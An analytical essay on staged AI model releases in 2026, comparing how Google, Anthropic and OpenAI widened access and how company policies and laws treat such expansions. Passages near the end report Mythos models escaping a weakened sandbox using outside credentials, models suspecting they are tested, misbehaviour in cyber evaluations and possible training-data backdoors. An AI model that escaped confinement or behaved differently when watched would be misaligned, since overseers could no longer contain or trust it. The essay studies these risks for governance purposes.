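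This preview had few outside users, but the condition for ending it was vague. Google gave no date for public release, and *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) said release would come once Google was convinced the model was robust enough, which nobody outside the company could have checked. Google was convinced within 13 days, and on 13 October it opened Argon to paying API customers and to subscribers on two of its plans. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that free users still had to wait.

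The fortnight seems more likely to have been the first step of a launch than a test that Argon could have failed, because on 30 September Google had already announced the API prices and named the customers who would come next. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* relays two reasons for this order that Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini model product, gave CNBC. She said that starting this way "gives us more confidence" and that it put the model in defenders' hands as soon as possible. The second reason would justify the restriction even if Google learned nothing from it, although 13 days is a short head start for anyone who has to repair a hospital's software.

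Google did use the time for safeguards. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google strengthened its protections against misuse alongside the wide release, and described three real-time checks against jailbreaks. The first analyses each request in the context of the conversation, the second uses the model's internal components to catch harmful inputs that look harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and ends a conversation that turns dangerous.

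The safety documents were much fuller than in 2025. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a close reading of them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report. He noted that Google couldn't rule out that the model had reached several of its thresholds. He welcomed the length but had no way to interpret many of the scores.

The card has the same date as the wide release, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated only October. Either way, outsiders had little or no time to read 217 pages before paying customers began using the model. The two weeks when only vetted partners had access would have been a good time to publish a draft, because critics could have raised serious gaps before the wide release.

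### What real use can find

Anthropic justified its browser pilot by arguing that internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the attacks criminals invent. This is surely true of everyday faults, since a thousand people will soon discover that an agent misreads a common calendar app or interrupts them too often.

A small pilot can easily look safe just because it has too few users to encounter rare attacks. Suppose, using invented frequencies, that each of 1,000 users sends the agent to 50 pages a day, and that one page in a million contains an attack aimed at it. In three weeks, the agent would encounter about one attack, which would probably fail at Anthropic's launch success rate for attacks of 11.2 per cent. With a million users, it would encounter 50 attacks a day, and five or six would succeed. The real pilot was also less risky than general use,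 because Anthropic had asked for people without sensitive setups, and criminals had little to gain from attacking a product that almost nobody had.

Anthropic's published results fit this. The November figures came from an automated attacker, and professional testers supplied the harder attacks of 2026. Anthropic says that some of the attacks it trains Claude on also came from real-world monitoring, but it hasn't published how many, or whether any user lost anything. As far as outsiders can tell, the main benefit of the cap was that few people were exposed while the testers worked. That is a good reason to hold a preview, but the benefit ends when the cap is lifted.

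A preview feature can harm people who never agreed to try it. If an agent forwards a confidential email from a subscriber's doctor, it harms the doctor. The developer can't point to its warnings if the doctor complains, as it could with the subscriber, because only the subscriber saw them.

On balance, the first weeks of the browser pilot support the case for previews, because Anthropic published an unfavorable figure and limited the number of users while it worked to improve that figure. The later months support it less, since the number of users grew faster than the evidence. The Gemini 2.5 Pro release supports the critics, because the public got the model weeks before its model card. Developers could answer much of the critics' objection by keeping the cap on users until the safety report has been public for a few weeks, and by setting a date to close the preview unless they have published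 new results.

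## What the rules require before access is widened

A rule about releasing AI models can apply when a developer releases a new model, changes one it already sells, or lets more people use an unchanged one. Widening access usually changes only who can use the model. Most company policies and laws of 2026 concern new and changed models, so a developer can often add users without reassessing the model or publishing anything.

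A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. A large developer sells a model with strong hacking skills in California, New York and the European Union. At launch it publishes a full system card and gives 2,000 vetted security professionals access without the cyber block. Three months later it admits 18,000 more, so ten times as many people now have the capability. The weights, the tools and the vetting standards stay the same.

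### Anthropic's test is capability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised on 8 July, commits the company to publishing two kinds of analysis. One covers a single model, and Anthropic publishes it when it publicly deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research.

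Neither the hypothetical expansion nor a release to the whole public would meet this test, because the launch system card counts as a public analysis and the model is no more capable than it was at launch. A developer with this rule can therefore publish its analysis alongside a small preview and make the general release later without having to publish another. The policy also has no threshold for hacking, which Anthropic covers in its separate compliance framework.

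Anthropic also publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Each report describes the safeguards, and Anthropic must then either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. If the restricted capability were in biology instead of hacking, a tenfold expansion of access might well be noteworthy enough to report.

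Readers would learn about an expansion of access afterwards. A report describes the position on a date up to 30 days before publication, so an expansion the day after that date could go unreported for nearly seven months. In that time, 20,000 users could accumulate about 4.2 million user-days, compared with 180,000 for the original 2,000 users in their first three months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, so the next is due between November and February.

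Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may still review an expansion of access before it happens. The officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions and checks major contracts, including deployment partnerships, against the policy. Anthropic doesn't define "relevant" or promise to publish the officer's reasons.

Outside review is required even less often, only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge Anthropic's conclusions. A model is highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls this "a very high bar". Neither condition for review depends on the number of users.

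The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. Outsiders sometimes comment anyway. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, questioned a risk report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

An earlier version of the policy distinguished between kinds of user. From October 2024, a model that needed Anthropic's stricter safeguards had to pass intensive red-teaming (attacks by testers) before general access. For sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead, so opening a model to the public after a vetted release meant meeting a different standard.

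In its change log, Anthropic (2026) calls the February 2026 version of the policy a comprehensive rewrite. The company still promises not to weaken its existing protections for known chemical and biological weapons, including access controls for trusted users, but it no longer sets a separate test for extending a capability from those users to everyone. The old test wouldn't have applied to the hypothetical expansion, since all 20,000 users are vetted, but it would have applied to a later release to everyone.

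### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to covering a change in who can use a model. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still relied on the April 2025 version when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September.

Under that text, OpenAI must reassess a model after any "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that leaves its earlier report on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant features. Adding users isn't among them, though the list is only illustrative.

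Whether the tenfold expansion counts depends on how OpenAI justified the original release. If the company relied on robust safeguards, which should work against anyone, the old report may still apply. If it relied on trust in the users, it has to show that its vetting works as well for 20,000 people as for 2,000.

OpenAI can also rely on monitoring to catch abusers in time, but whether this works depends on the staff's workload. Suppose 2,000 users set off 50 alerts a day and the staff can investigate 100. At the same rate, 20,000 users would set off 500, and the staff would never investigate four out of five. Wider access would make the safeguard much weaker even if the software stayed the same.

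OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, but management can act without it. OpenAI promises to publish its results for "major deployments" but doesn't define the term, so it could reasonably decide that the expansion needed a new internal assessment and still publish nothing.

OpenAI also lists gradual deployment to wider groups of users as a safeguard. This makes sense because a developer that expands in steps can notice abuse before it spreads. But the safeguard only works if someone examines the evidence from each step before taking the next. The framework sets no minimum time between steps and no level of abuse that would halt the expansion.

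Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before the external launch of any model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced a risk to a manageable level. Adding vetted users to an existing scheme may not count as a launch, but offering the model to the general public for the first time probably would.

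### When the law counts a model as deployed

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.

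The exemption therefore covers limited testing by outsiders but not limited use. Anthropic's Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so that preview looks like a deployment despite its name and small number of users. The two weeks when only vetted experts had Gemini 4 Argon are harder to classify, because Google wanted their feedback and also wanted to help them defend their systems. A developer that wants to delay its report has a reason to describe early users as testers.

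If a preview counts as testing, the exemption lets the developer wait to publish its report until it first offers the model for ordinary use, which may be when exposure starts to grow quickly. If the preview counts as deployment, the public gets the report earlier, but the developer can add any number of users without publishing another. In the hypothetical case, the 2,000 professionals were already using the model for their work. The model is neither new nor modified when the other 18,000 arrive, so SB 53 requires no new transparency report.

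The law doesn't define how much modification is substantial, but a large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides. Anthropic has proposed a similar standard for transparency laws, under which developers would publish a system card at deployment and update it if they substantially modify the model. Giving new users access to an unchanged model wouldn't require an update under that proposal either.

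According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments limited the framework requirement to large frontier developers and let smaller ones, those making less than $500 million, publish a less demanding transparency report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so the answer under it is probably the same. These state rules may not last. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that a bill Anthropic drafted for Congress would override significant parts of state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin's criticisms at length, citing the company's support for SB 53 among other things.

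The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer first supplies the model on the EU market as part of its business, whether or not it charges. A commercial preview for a few customers can therefore be enough for the duties to begin. Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it send the AI Office a model report, which they have to keep up to date but needn't publish in full.

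Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applies that duty by updating the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". One of the framework's examples is when the model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases the risk. A tenfold expansion of a hacking capability could qualify, but OpenAI might conclude that its safeguards kept the additional risk small.

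OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last report. So if OpenAI widened access to a model without changing its weights, the six-month review normally wouldn't lead to an update, and OpenAI would have to notice the increase in risk some other way.

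This document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, written to meet the company's legal obligations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a separate company policy, treats a change in deployment conditions as a reason for reassessment. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it writes to satisfy regulators. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, so a company could give a promise about expanding access much more force by moving it into that framework.

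### The result for ten times as many users

| Rule | What the expansion requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Neither | The model is no more capable, and the policy has no threshold for hacking |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Review if the earlier reports no longer apply; publication only if the deployment is "major" | OpenAI decides both questions |
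| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Probably neither | More vetted users are not clearly a new launch |
| EU Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | Review and an updated report to the AI Office if the risk has materially increased; full publication not required | The developer judges the increase |
| California's SB 53 | Neither | The model is neither new nor substantially modified |
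| New York's RAISE Act | Probably neither | It closely follows California's approach |

None of these rules clearly requires the developer to review the expansion and tell the public about it beforehand. Two might require a review, but the developer decides whether they apply. If the developer had instead given its existing 2,000 users a substantially improved model, California would have required a new transparency report, even though access would not have widened.

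The gap matters less when developers replace their models often. Anthropic released versions of Fable and Mythos in June, September and November 2026, and outsiders may see new test results with each new model. A new system card could also cover an expansion of access made at the same time, if the developer chose to discuss it. But nobody designed release schedules to coincide with expansions, and a developer can add users the week after a launch.

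### Can the first assessment cover later users?

A developer can reply that it has already done the necessary testing. If it tested the model with the safeguards off, it measured what the most dangerous user could do, and that doesn't change when more people get access. Repeating the test on the same weights would waste time that staff could spend testing the safeguards.

This is a good reply about capability. It is incomplete as a reply about risk, which also depends on how many people have access and what they are like. A simple model of the expected harm is

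H = N × m × p × h

where N is the number of users, m is the share who are malicious, p is the chance that a malicious user gets past the remaining safeguards and monitoring, and h is the harm such a user can then do. A test without safeguards informs only h. If N rises tenfold and nothing else changes, so does the expected harm.

A larger group also makes it almost certain that some users are malicious. At the invented rate used earlier, one bad user in 1,000, a group of 2,000 has about a 14 per cent chance of containing no bad users. For a group of 20,000, the chance is about one in 500 million. A developer assessing the larger group therefore has to assume that some members will try to abuse the model.

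A developer that plans for wider access from the start can assess a later stage in advance. Its first assessment can cover that stage if the developer used the later number of users, assumed that some were malicious, and still found the safeguards strong enough. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or stress tests because it can reuse earlier ones. That is reasonable when the conditions match those it tested.

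A new tool can make the same weights much more dangerous, for example by letting a model that could only write code at launch run that code for days without supervision. Even a test with the safeguards off may have missed this danger. OpenAI tailors its tests to the access it expects people to have, and says, for example, that it would try fine-tuning a model if it planned to release the weights. Testers preparing for a narrow launch may therefore leave out techniques that become relevant only when the developer widens access.

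New kinds of user can also undermine the original assessment. In its 2024 plans for tiered access, Anthropic described vetting partners as a "compensating control" that makes up for weaker safeguards when a partner's work requires them. Anthropic would judge how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its work would be. If a developer first admits hospital security teams and later accepts individuals with little more than an identity document, it has weakened the control that justified removing the block. The capability test is still valid, but m and p may be higher.

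Evidence also gets out of date as people discover better ways to use the model and outsiders find new jailbreaks. Newer evidence can also support expansion. If a rival has released a similar capability to everyone, an attacker gains less from the restricted model, and OpenAI's committee takes such deployments into account. The developer has to check again to know whether the current evidence supports wider access.

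A reasonable objection to requiring a full assessment for every expansion is that a developer facing months of testing each time it added users might skip the intermediate steps and open the model to everyone at once. Frequent assessments can also be worse. Anthropic's original policy set a three-month testing interval, and the company found that its staff were prioritizing frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over improving their methods. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

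A more practical rule would make the developer state in advance what its first assessment covers. OpenAI already documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. It could add a maximum number of users, the tools, the vetting standard and the date after which it would need newer evidence. The developer could then expand access within those limits immediately. To go beyond them, it would reassess only what had changed, such as the workload of its monitoring staff, and publish a short account before admitting anyone else.

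A developer could set the maximum so high that it would never be reached. But if the developer published the maximum at launch, outsiders could challenge it while the model still had few users.

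## What happened when access was widened

Anthropic widened access to its Mythos-class models six times between June and November 2026, not counting its narrowing of Fable 5's biology block in August. Three times it launched a new model and published a system card with it. The other three times it offered an existing model to more people, and its announcements included no new model tests. Outsiders therefore learned more about the expansions that came with a launch.

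A developer may have reviewed a decision to widen access even if its announcement included no test results. Each of the existing models already had a system card, and Anthropic's staff may have checked things they didn't publish. Outsiders can only compare what developers make public, so the table uses public information to compare the main expansions of 2026 and two older OpenAI releases, counting time from the first restricted launch.

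| Date | What opened | Time since first launch | Evidence published with it | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | GPT-2 with 355 million parameters | 3 months | Sample text from all four sizes | Anyone, on the smaller size |
| August 2019 | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters | 6 months | First version of a report on the release | Anyone, on the smaller sizes |
| November 2019 | GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters | 9 months | Updated report | Anyone, on the smaller sizes |
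| September 2022 | Editing uploaded photos of faces in DALL·E 2 | 5 months | A statement that safeguards had improved | Not stated |
| 2 June 2026 | Mythos Preview for about 150 more organisations | 56 days | A count of flaws that partners had found | UK AISI, in May |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 for the public | 63 days | System card | UK AISI, METR and several companies |
| 21 August 2026 | Code scans by Mythos 5 for Claude Enterprise customers | 136 days | No new tests | None named |
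| 1 September 2026 | Finding flaws in source code with Fable 5.1, for the public | 147 days | System card | METR and others |
| 6 October 2026 | Applications for Mythos 5.1 from security professionals | 182 days | No new tests | None named |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2, with about 55 per cent fewer blocks | 216 days | System card | UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design |

### GPT-2's four sizes and DALL·E 2's faces

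In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months, which it called a staged release. The sizes grew from 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model) in February to 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI used the time between releases to look for problems.

The May step was unusually well designed. OpenAI released the second size along with text samples from all four, including the two it was still holding back. Researchers could use the samples to look for biases and to train software that detects machine-written text. They had about six months to prepare before anyone could download the largest model. In the 2026 expansions, outsiders who got any evidence mostly got it on the same day as the product.

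OpenAI had good reason to be careful with GPT-2, because it was publishing the weights and couldn't take back a release that went wrong. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can reverse an expansion of access, so it can reasonably expand with less certainty and has less reason to show its evidence first.

DALL·E 2 is an early example of a developer loosening a feature gate on an image model. When OpenAI launched it in April 2022, users couldn't edit uploaded photos of real people's faces, a feature that would have made it easy to produce convincing fakes. In September OpenAI allowed such edits, saying it had improved its safeguards. That may well have been true, but outsiders couldn't check it.

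### From 50 organisations to the public in 63 days

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It published a system card for this small release. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it didn't intend to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model, and hoped eventually to release other models in Mythos Preview's class.

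Anthropic also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned from the project. The next two expansions came before that deadline, although by then the company had published a count of the flaws its partners had found.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that this version outperformed earlier versions of Mythos, completing one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. So when Anthropic decided on its next expansion, the best outside evidence was that the newer version was more dangerous than the one AISI had tested in April. If the new partners received the newer version, the April system card may have understated what they could do with it.

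On 2 June, Anthropic opened the preview to about 150 more organisations, roughly quadrupling the total. To justify the expansion, it said it had spent several weeks consulting existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government, and that each new organisation had to meet its security requirements before getting access. The announcement included no new tests of the model.

Outsiders would have learned more from a report on the first eight weeks of access than from repeated capability tests on the same model, which would probably have taught them little. The report could have covered whether any partner had gone beyond approved work, whether intruders had tried to take over accounts, and how quickly Anthropic's staff had dealt with alerts. Anthropic reported the main benefit of the first stage, the flaws found, but published nothing comparable about misuse. Even a statement that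 it had looked for misuse and found none would have been useful.

The June expansion added little exposure before the next step, which counts in its favour. Suppose each organisation had 20 people using the model (an invented figure). The original 50 partners would have accumulated 56,000 user-days by 2 June. The 150 new partners could have added at most 21,000 in the following week, and probably added fewer because they had to pass the security checks first. But Anthropic let partners keep their access and upgrade to Mythos 5, so the exposure from the June decision continued to grow long after that week.

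On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" them. CyberScoop reported that the company would not release Mythos-class models to the public because it lacked such safeguards. Seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and said the model's safeguards were robust enough.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. By 5 June, participants in the bug bounty had attacked a similar set of safeguards at length, so Anthropic must have had a working version and was presumably still checking it. But a hospital reading the first announcement would have had no reason to expect a public launch within the week.

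### What came with the public launch

Fable 5 runs on a new model, so Anthropic kept to its plan of not releasing Mythos Preview. But the new model was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April, so the safeguards had to contain somewhat more capability. When encouraged to continue after stopping early, Mythos 5 earned an average of 10.75 of the 16 flags on ExploitBench, against 9.90 for Mythos Preview. It produced a working Firefox exploit in 88.4 per cent of trials, against 70.8 per cent for Mythos Preview.

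The safeguards had improved a good deal in the meantime. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73 per cent of the short hacking tasks on Opus 4.7, 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 and only 5 per cent on Fable 5. This is the best evidence that Anthropic used the time well, and it matches the April plan to try safeguards on Opus models first. Part of the drop must reflect a stricter policy rather than better detection, because Anthropic deliberately blocked security work on Fable 5 that it allowed on Opus 4.8.

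Outsiders tested more aspects of this launch than of the previous step. Besides the attacks on the cyber safeguards, a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte probed the model's biology skills, and METR gave a pre-release version 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

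METR added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. AISI's testers were also short of time. Anthropic had been working towards this launch for two months, so it could presumably have given both groups longer.

Anthropic also assessed two risks that it had left out of its alignment assessment for Mythos Preview. Both involve harm that the model might cause on its own initiative, and they arise only when more kinds of organisation can use it.

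The first risk is that the model might undermine research at another AI developer. Anthropic relied mainly on tests suggesting that the model had no consistent goals that would lead to sabotage, and on terms and new safeguards that discouraged rival developers from using Fable 5 for such research. It gave less weight to monitoring because it can see much less of what happens at another company than at its own.

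The second is that the model might undermine decisions in a major government, for example by shaping the information that reaches officials or by exploiting weaknesses in critical systems. Anthropic again relied on the model's apparent lack of such goals, and it expected governments to be slow to depend on AI for important decisions. But it couldn't fully rule out that an outsider had planted a backdoor through the training data, and it had only limited visibility into how governments use the model.

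For both risks, Anthropic's evidence that the model would behave the same way in these settings came from "a few very lightweight assessments". Anthropic had already considered both risks for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so it mostly compared the model with Opus 4.8. It concluded that the overall risk from misaligned behaviour remained very low.

Even so, this is the clearest case in the Mythos sequence of a developer asking new safety questions because the users had changed. No capability test in April would have answered them. Before smaller expansions, a developer could likewise list the kinds of organisation it is about to admit and ask what could go wrong at each.

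### Looser gates after the public launch

In its next large expansion, on 21 August, Anthropic let Claude Enterprise customers run Claude Security scans with Mythos 5, but it didn't give new customers direct access to the model. Customers who want help applying a fix that the scanner suggests use the models they already have.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. This is a good reason to expect less misuse per user through a restricted interface, and it may justify a lighter review. Some danger remains because a list of unpatched flaws also helps attackers. Anthropic intends customers to scan code they own, but a company may own the code in products that thousands of others run. The announcement included no test of how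 well the restricted interface resists attempts to bypass it.

On 1 September, Fable 5.1 allowed users at every level to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the first time Anthropic had clearly opened that work to the public. Supporters of wider access had been asking for this. Chris Boehm, a field technology chief at the security company Zero Networks, had welcomed the earlier Fable 5 in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). He argued that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry", but that defenders can keep up with attackers once everyone can point the model at their own code.

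There was much more evidence this time. The system card for Fable 5.1 included tests of how well the model found vulnerabilities, the skill Anthropic was making more widely available, and tests of attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Because the model was better at hacking than Fable 5, Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin around the tasks it still blocked.

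In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from very low to low, after its models had misbehaved during cyber evaluations. Letting users search their own code for bugs doesn't obviously increase that risk, but the two changes show why a developer shouldn't assume that a June assessment still holds in September.

When Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October, it moved the existing Glasswing partners into the top tier and promised every tier "new models moving forward". By November, Anthropic was inviting security teams to apply for Mythos 5.2 "and future models".

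An approved team may therefore get a stronger model without anyone reconsidering whether the team should have it. Mythos 5.2 arrived 34 days after the expansion. On a test in which models try to rediscover 1,829 published flaws, it found 89.6 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The new model had its own system card and outside testing, but the wording doesn't mention reviewing the users again. A small firm's account security might be good enough for one model but not for its successor.

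Models usually improve a little at a time, so re-vetting every team for every release would be a waste. Re-vetting would make more sense after a jump like the one that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The company could say that approval covers future models up to some level of capability, and that users must reapply for models above that level.

The November launch also loosened restrictions on the public product. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent, and Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, customers benefit without any loss of safety. But a count of blocks mostly measures convenience, so a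 developer has to repeat its attack tests with the new settings to support the claim about robustness.

Later tests can also show how models that people are already using behave. Anthropic ran its newest models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to confine a model. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, in 39 per cent. The rate has improved, but the public had been using Mythos 5 since June, apart from a suspension that began three days after launch.

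The fall may also be smaller in ordinary use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Exposure also grew because prices fell, which no vetting process covers. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 cost $10, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Mythos 5.2 at $8. The same partner can now do about three times as much work for the same money. User-days don't measure this increase, so a developer that counts only users will underestimate how much use of a restricted capability has grown.

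### Newer models in Daybreak

OpenAI has been more cautious about reducing refusals on new models for people it has already approved. In November 2026, members of Daybreak's Blue tier got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red organisations got fewer refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. A Blue member who moved from GPT-6 Sol to either newer version therefore got more refusals.

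There are two likely explanations. OpenAI may start each strong model in Red and extend it to Blue after gaining some experience, which would be staged release in the original sense. Or it may think the newer models are too capable for Blue and intend to keep them in Red. The first explanation fits GPT-6 Astra better. At its September launch, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. By November, Red organisations were getting fewer refusals from it, and OpenAI was working to extend that change to Blue.

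It is impossible to tell whether access to the Sol models was widened, because OpenAI's table lists current permissions without dates. GPT-6 Sol may have begun in Red or been in Blue from the start. The lack of test results on the help page isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped the tests, since it publishes those results in its system cards.

OpenAI also made a default more cautious. On earlier models, an API request that didn't specify a tier got the most permissive treatment the customer was approved for. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such a request gets the ordinary safeguards, though approved users can still ask for fewer refusals.

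OpenAI's method is less convenient for defenders than Anthropic's, because with Anthropic they can expect their existing approval to cover new models. The advantage of OpenAI's method is that somebody has to decide before a whole tier gets relaxed safeguards on a stronger model. The quality of that decision depends on the evidence behind it, and OpenAI could make the decision more credible by publishing a short note on what it learned from Red each time it extends a model to Blue.

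### How much harm a delay prevents

A simple invented example helps separate the effect of a preview from that of better safeguards. Expected harm is exposure (in user-days) times the misuse rate (harmful incidents per user-day). This assumes, for now, that every incident does the same amount of harm.

Suppose a developer gives a model to 10,000 vetted users for a 63-day preview and then to 10 million people for 180 days. The preview produces 630,000 user-days and the public stage produces 1.8 billion. Releasing the model to all 10 million people at the start would have produced 2.43 billion user-days over the same 243 days. The table compares these two plans with three others in which better safeguards cut the public misuse rate a hundredfold.

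| Plan | Expected harm compared with the first plan |
|---|---|
| Public for 243 days, original safeguards | 100 per cent |
| Preview for 63 days, then public with original safeguards | 74.1 per cent |
| Public for 243 days, better safeguards after day 63 | 26.7 per cent |
| Preview for 63 days, then public with better safeguards | 0.8 per cent |
| Public for 243 days, better safeguards from the start | 1.0 per cent |

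If the misuse rate never changes, the preview cuts expected harm by about 26 per cent. The whole reduction comes from delay, because the public goes without the model for 63 of the 243 days. Giving the model to nobody during those 63 days would have cut expected harm very slightly more. Critics of partial release have this outcome in mind, where the danger is delayed by two months but not otherwise reduced.

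If the developer uses the interval to build the better safeguards, expected harm falls by about 99 per cent. The preview accounts for only part of that reduction, since releasing the model to everyone and adding the safeguards on day 64 would still have cut the harm by 73 per cent. The preview removes 97 per cent of the harm that would remain in that case, because the public never has the model without the safeguards.

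A hundredfold improvement is an assumption made for convenience. Anthropic's closest actual figure is the automated attacker's success rate, which was about eleven times lower on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8. If the misuse rate fell by the same factor, a preview followed by the public launch would still cut expected harm by about 93 per cent. However, one automated attacker's success on simple tasks is only a rough guide to what criminals will achieve.

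The assumption that all incidents are equally harmful matters more. Vetted users work without some of the blocks, so a thief who takes over one of their accounts can do much more damage than a member of the public. If each incident in the preview did a hundred times as much harm, the preview would account for more than three-quarters of the harm left under the fourth plan, and the developer would have to worry more about its 10,000 vetted accounts than about its 10 million ordinary ones. The total harm would still be only about 3 per cent of the first plan's, so early access for defenders would still be worthwhile.

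The choice of baseline can also make a later expansion look safer than it is. Suppose that halfway through the public stage of the fourth plan, the developer loosens its blocks and the misuse rate doubles. Expected harm is still almost 99 per cent lower than in the first plan, so the developer can truthfully describe the loosening as a minor change. But expected harm is 48 per cent higher than it would have been if the blocks had stayed as they were. Decisions about loosening a gate should be based on the comparison with the previous setting, because nobody is still proposing the first plan.

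### When the safeguards already work

A developer arguably doesn't need to release a model to a few people first if it does a good job of finding the model's dangerous skills before launch, leaving a margin for what its tests may have missed, building safeguards that withstand attack and monitoring how people use the product. Most new models are also only a little more capable than those already on the market, so there is rarely a sudden jump in capability that a staged release could soften.

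The example's own figures support this argument. If the better safeguards exist on day one, an immediate public release leaves 1.0 per cent of the original harm, and a preview followed by public release leaves 0.8 per cent. Few people would withhold a useful product from millions of customers for two months to prevent another 0.2 per cent of the original harm.

But the conditions didn't hold in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Anthropic also lacked safeguards it trusted. Even on this argument, staging matters more when a small advance could enable catastrophic misuse or when a developer's other protections are weak. The argument is therefore no reason to think Anthropic should have skipped the preview.

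Defenders used the preview to find flaws before attackers had similar tools, and supporters of staging might object that the argument leaves out this benefit. But the benefit comes from giving defenders access, which a developer can do without making everyone else wait. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for its partners on the same day. With good enough safeguards, it could have done the same in April, and defenders would have had the same advantage over attackers. A developer with working safeguards therefore has no need to delay public release, but it still has reason to offer an access tier.

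The argument is weakest on how a developer knows that its safeguards work. Tests before launch can miss a jailbreak that a larger group of users will find. Suppose the safeguards fail completely and the developer takes two weeks to notice. With 10 million users, that is 140 million user-days at the original misuse rate, compared with 1.4 million if the developer had started with 100,000 ordinary users. A short first stage adds little delay and is a worthwhile precaution if its users are likely to reveal the failure.

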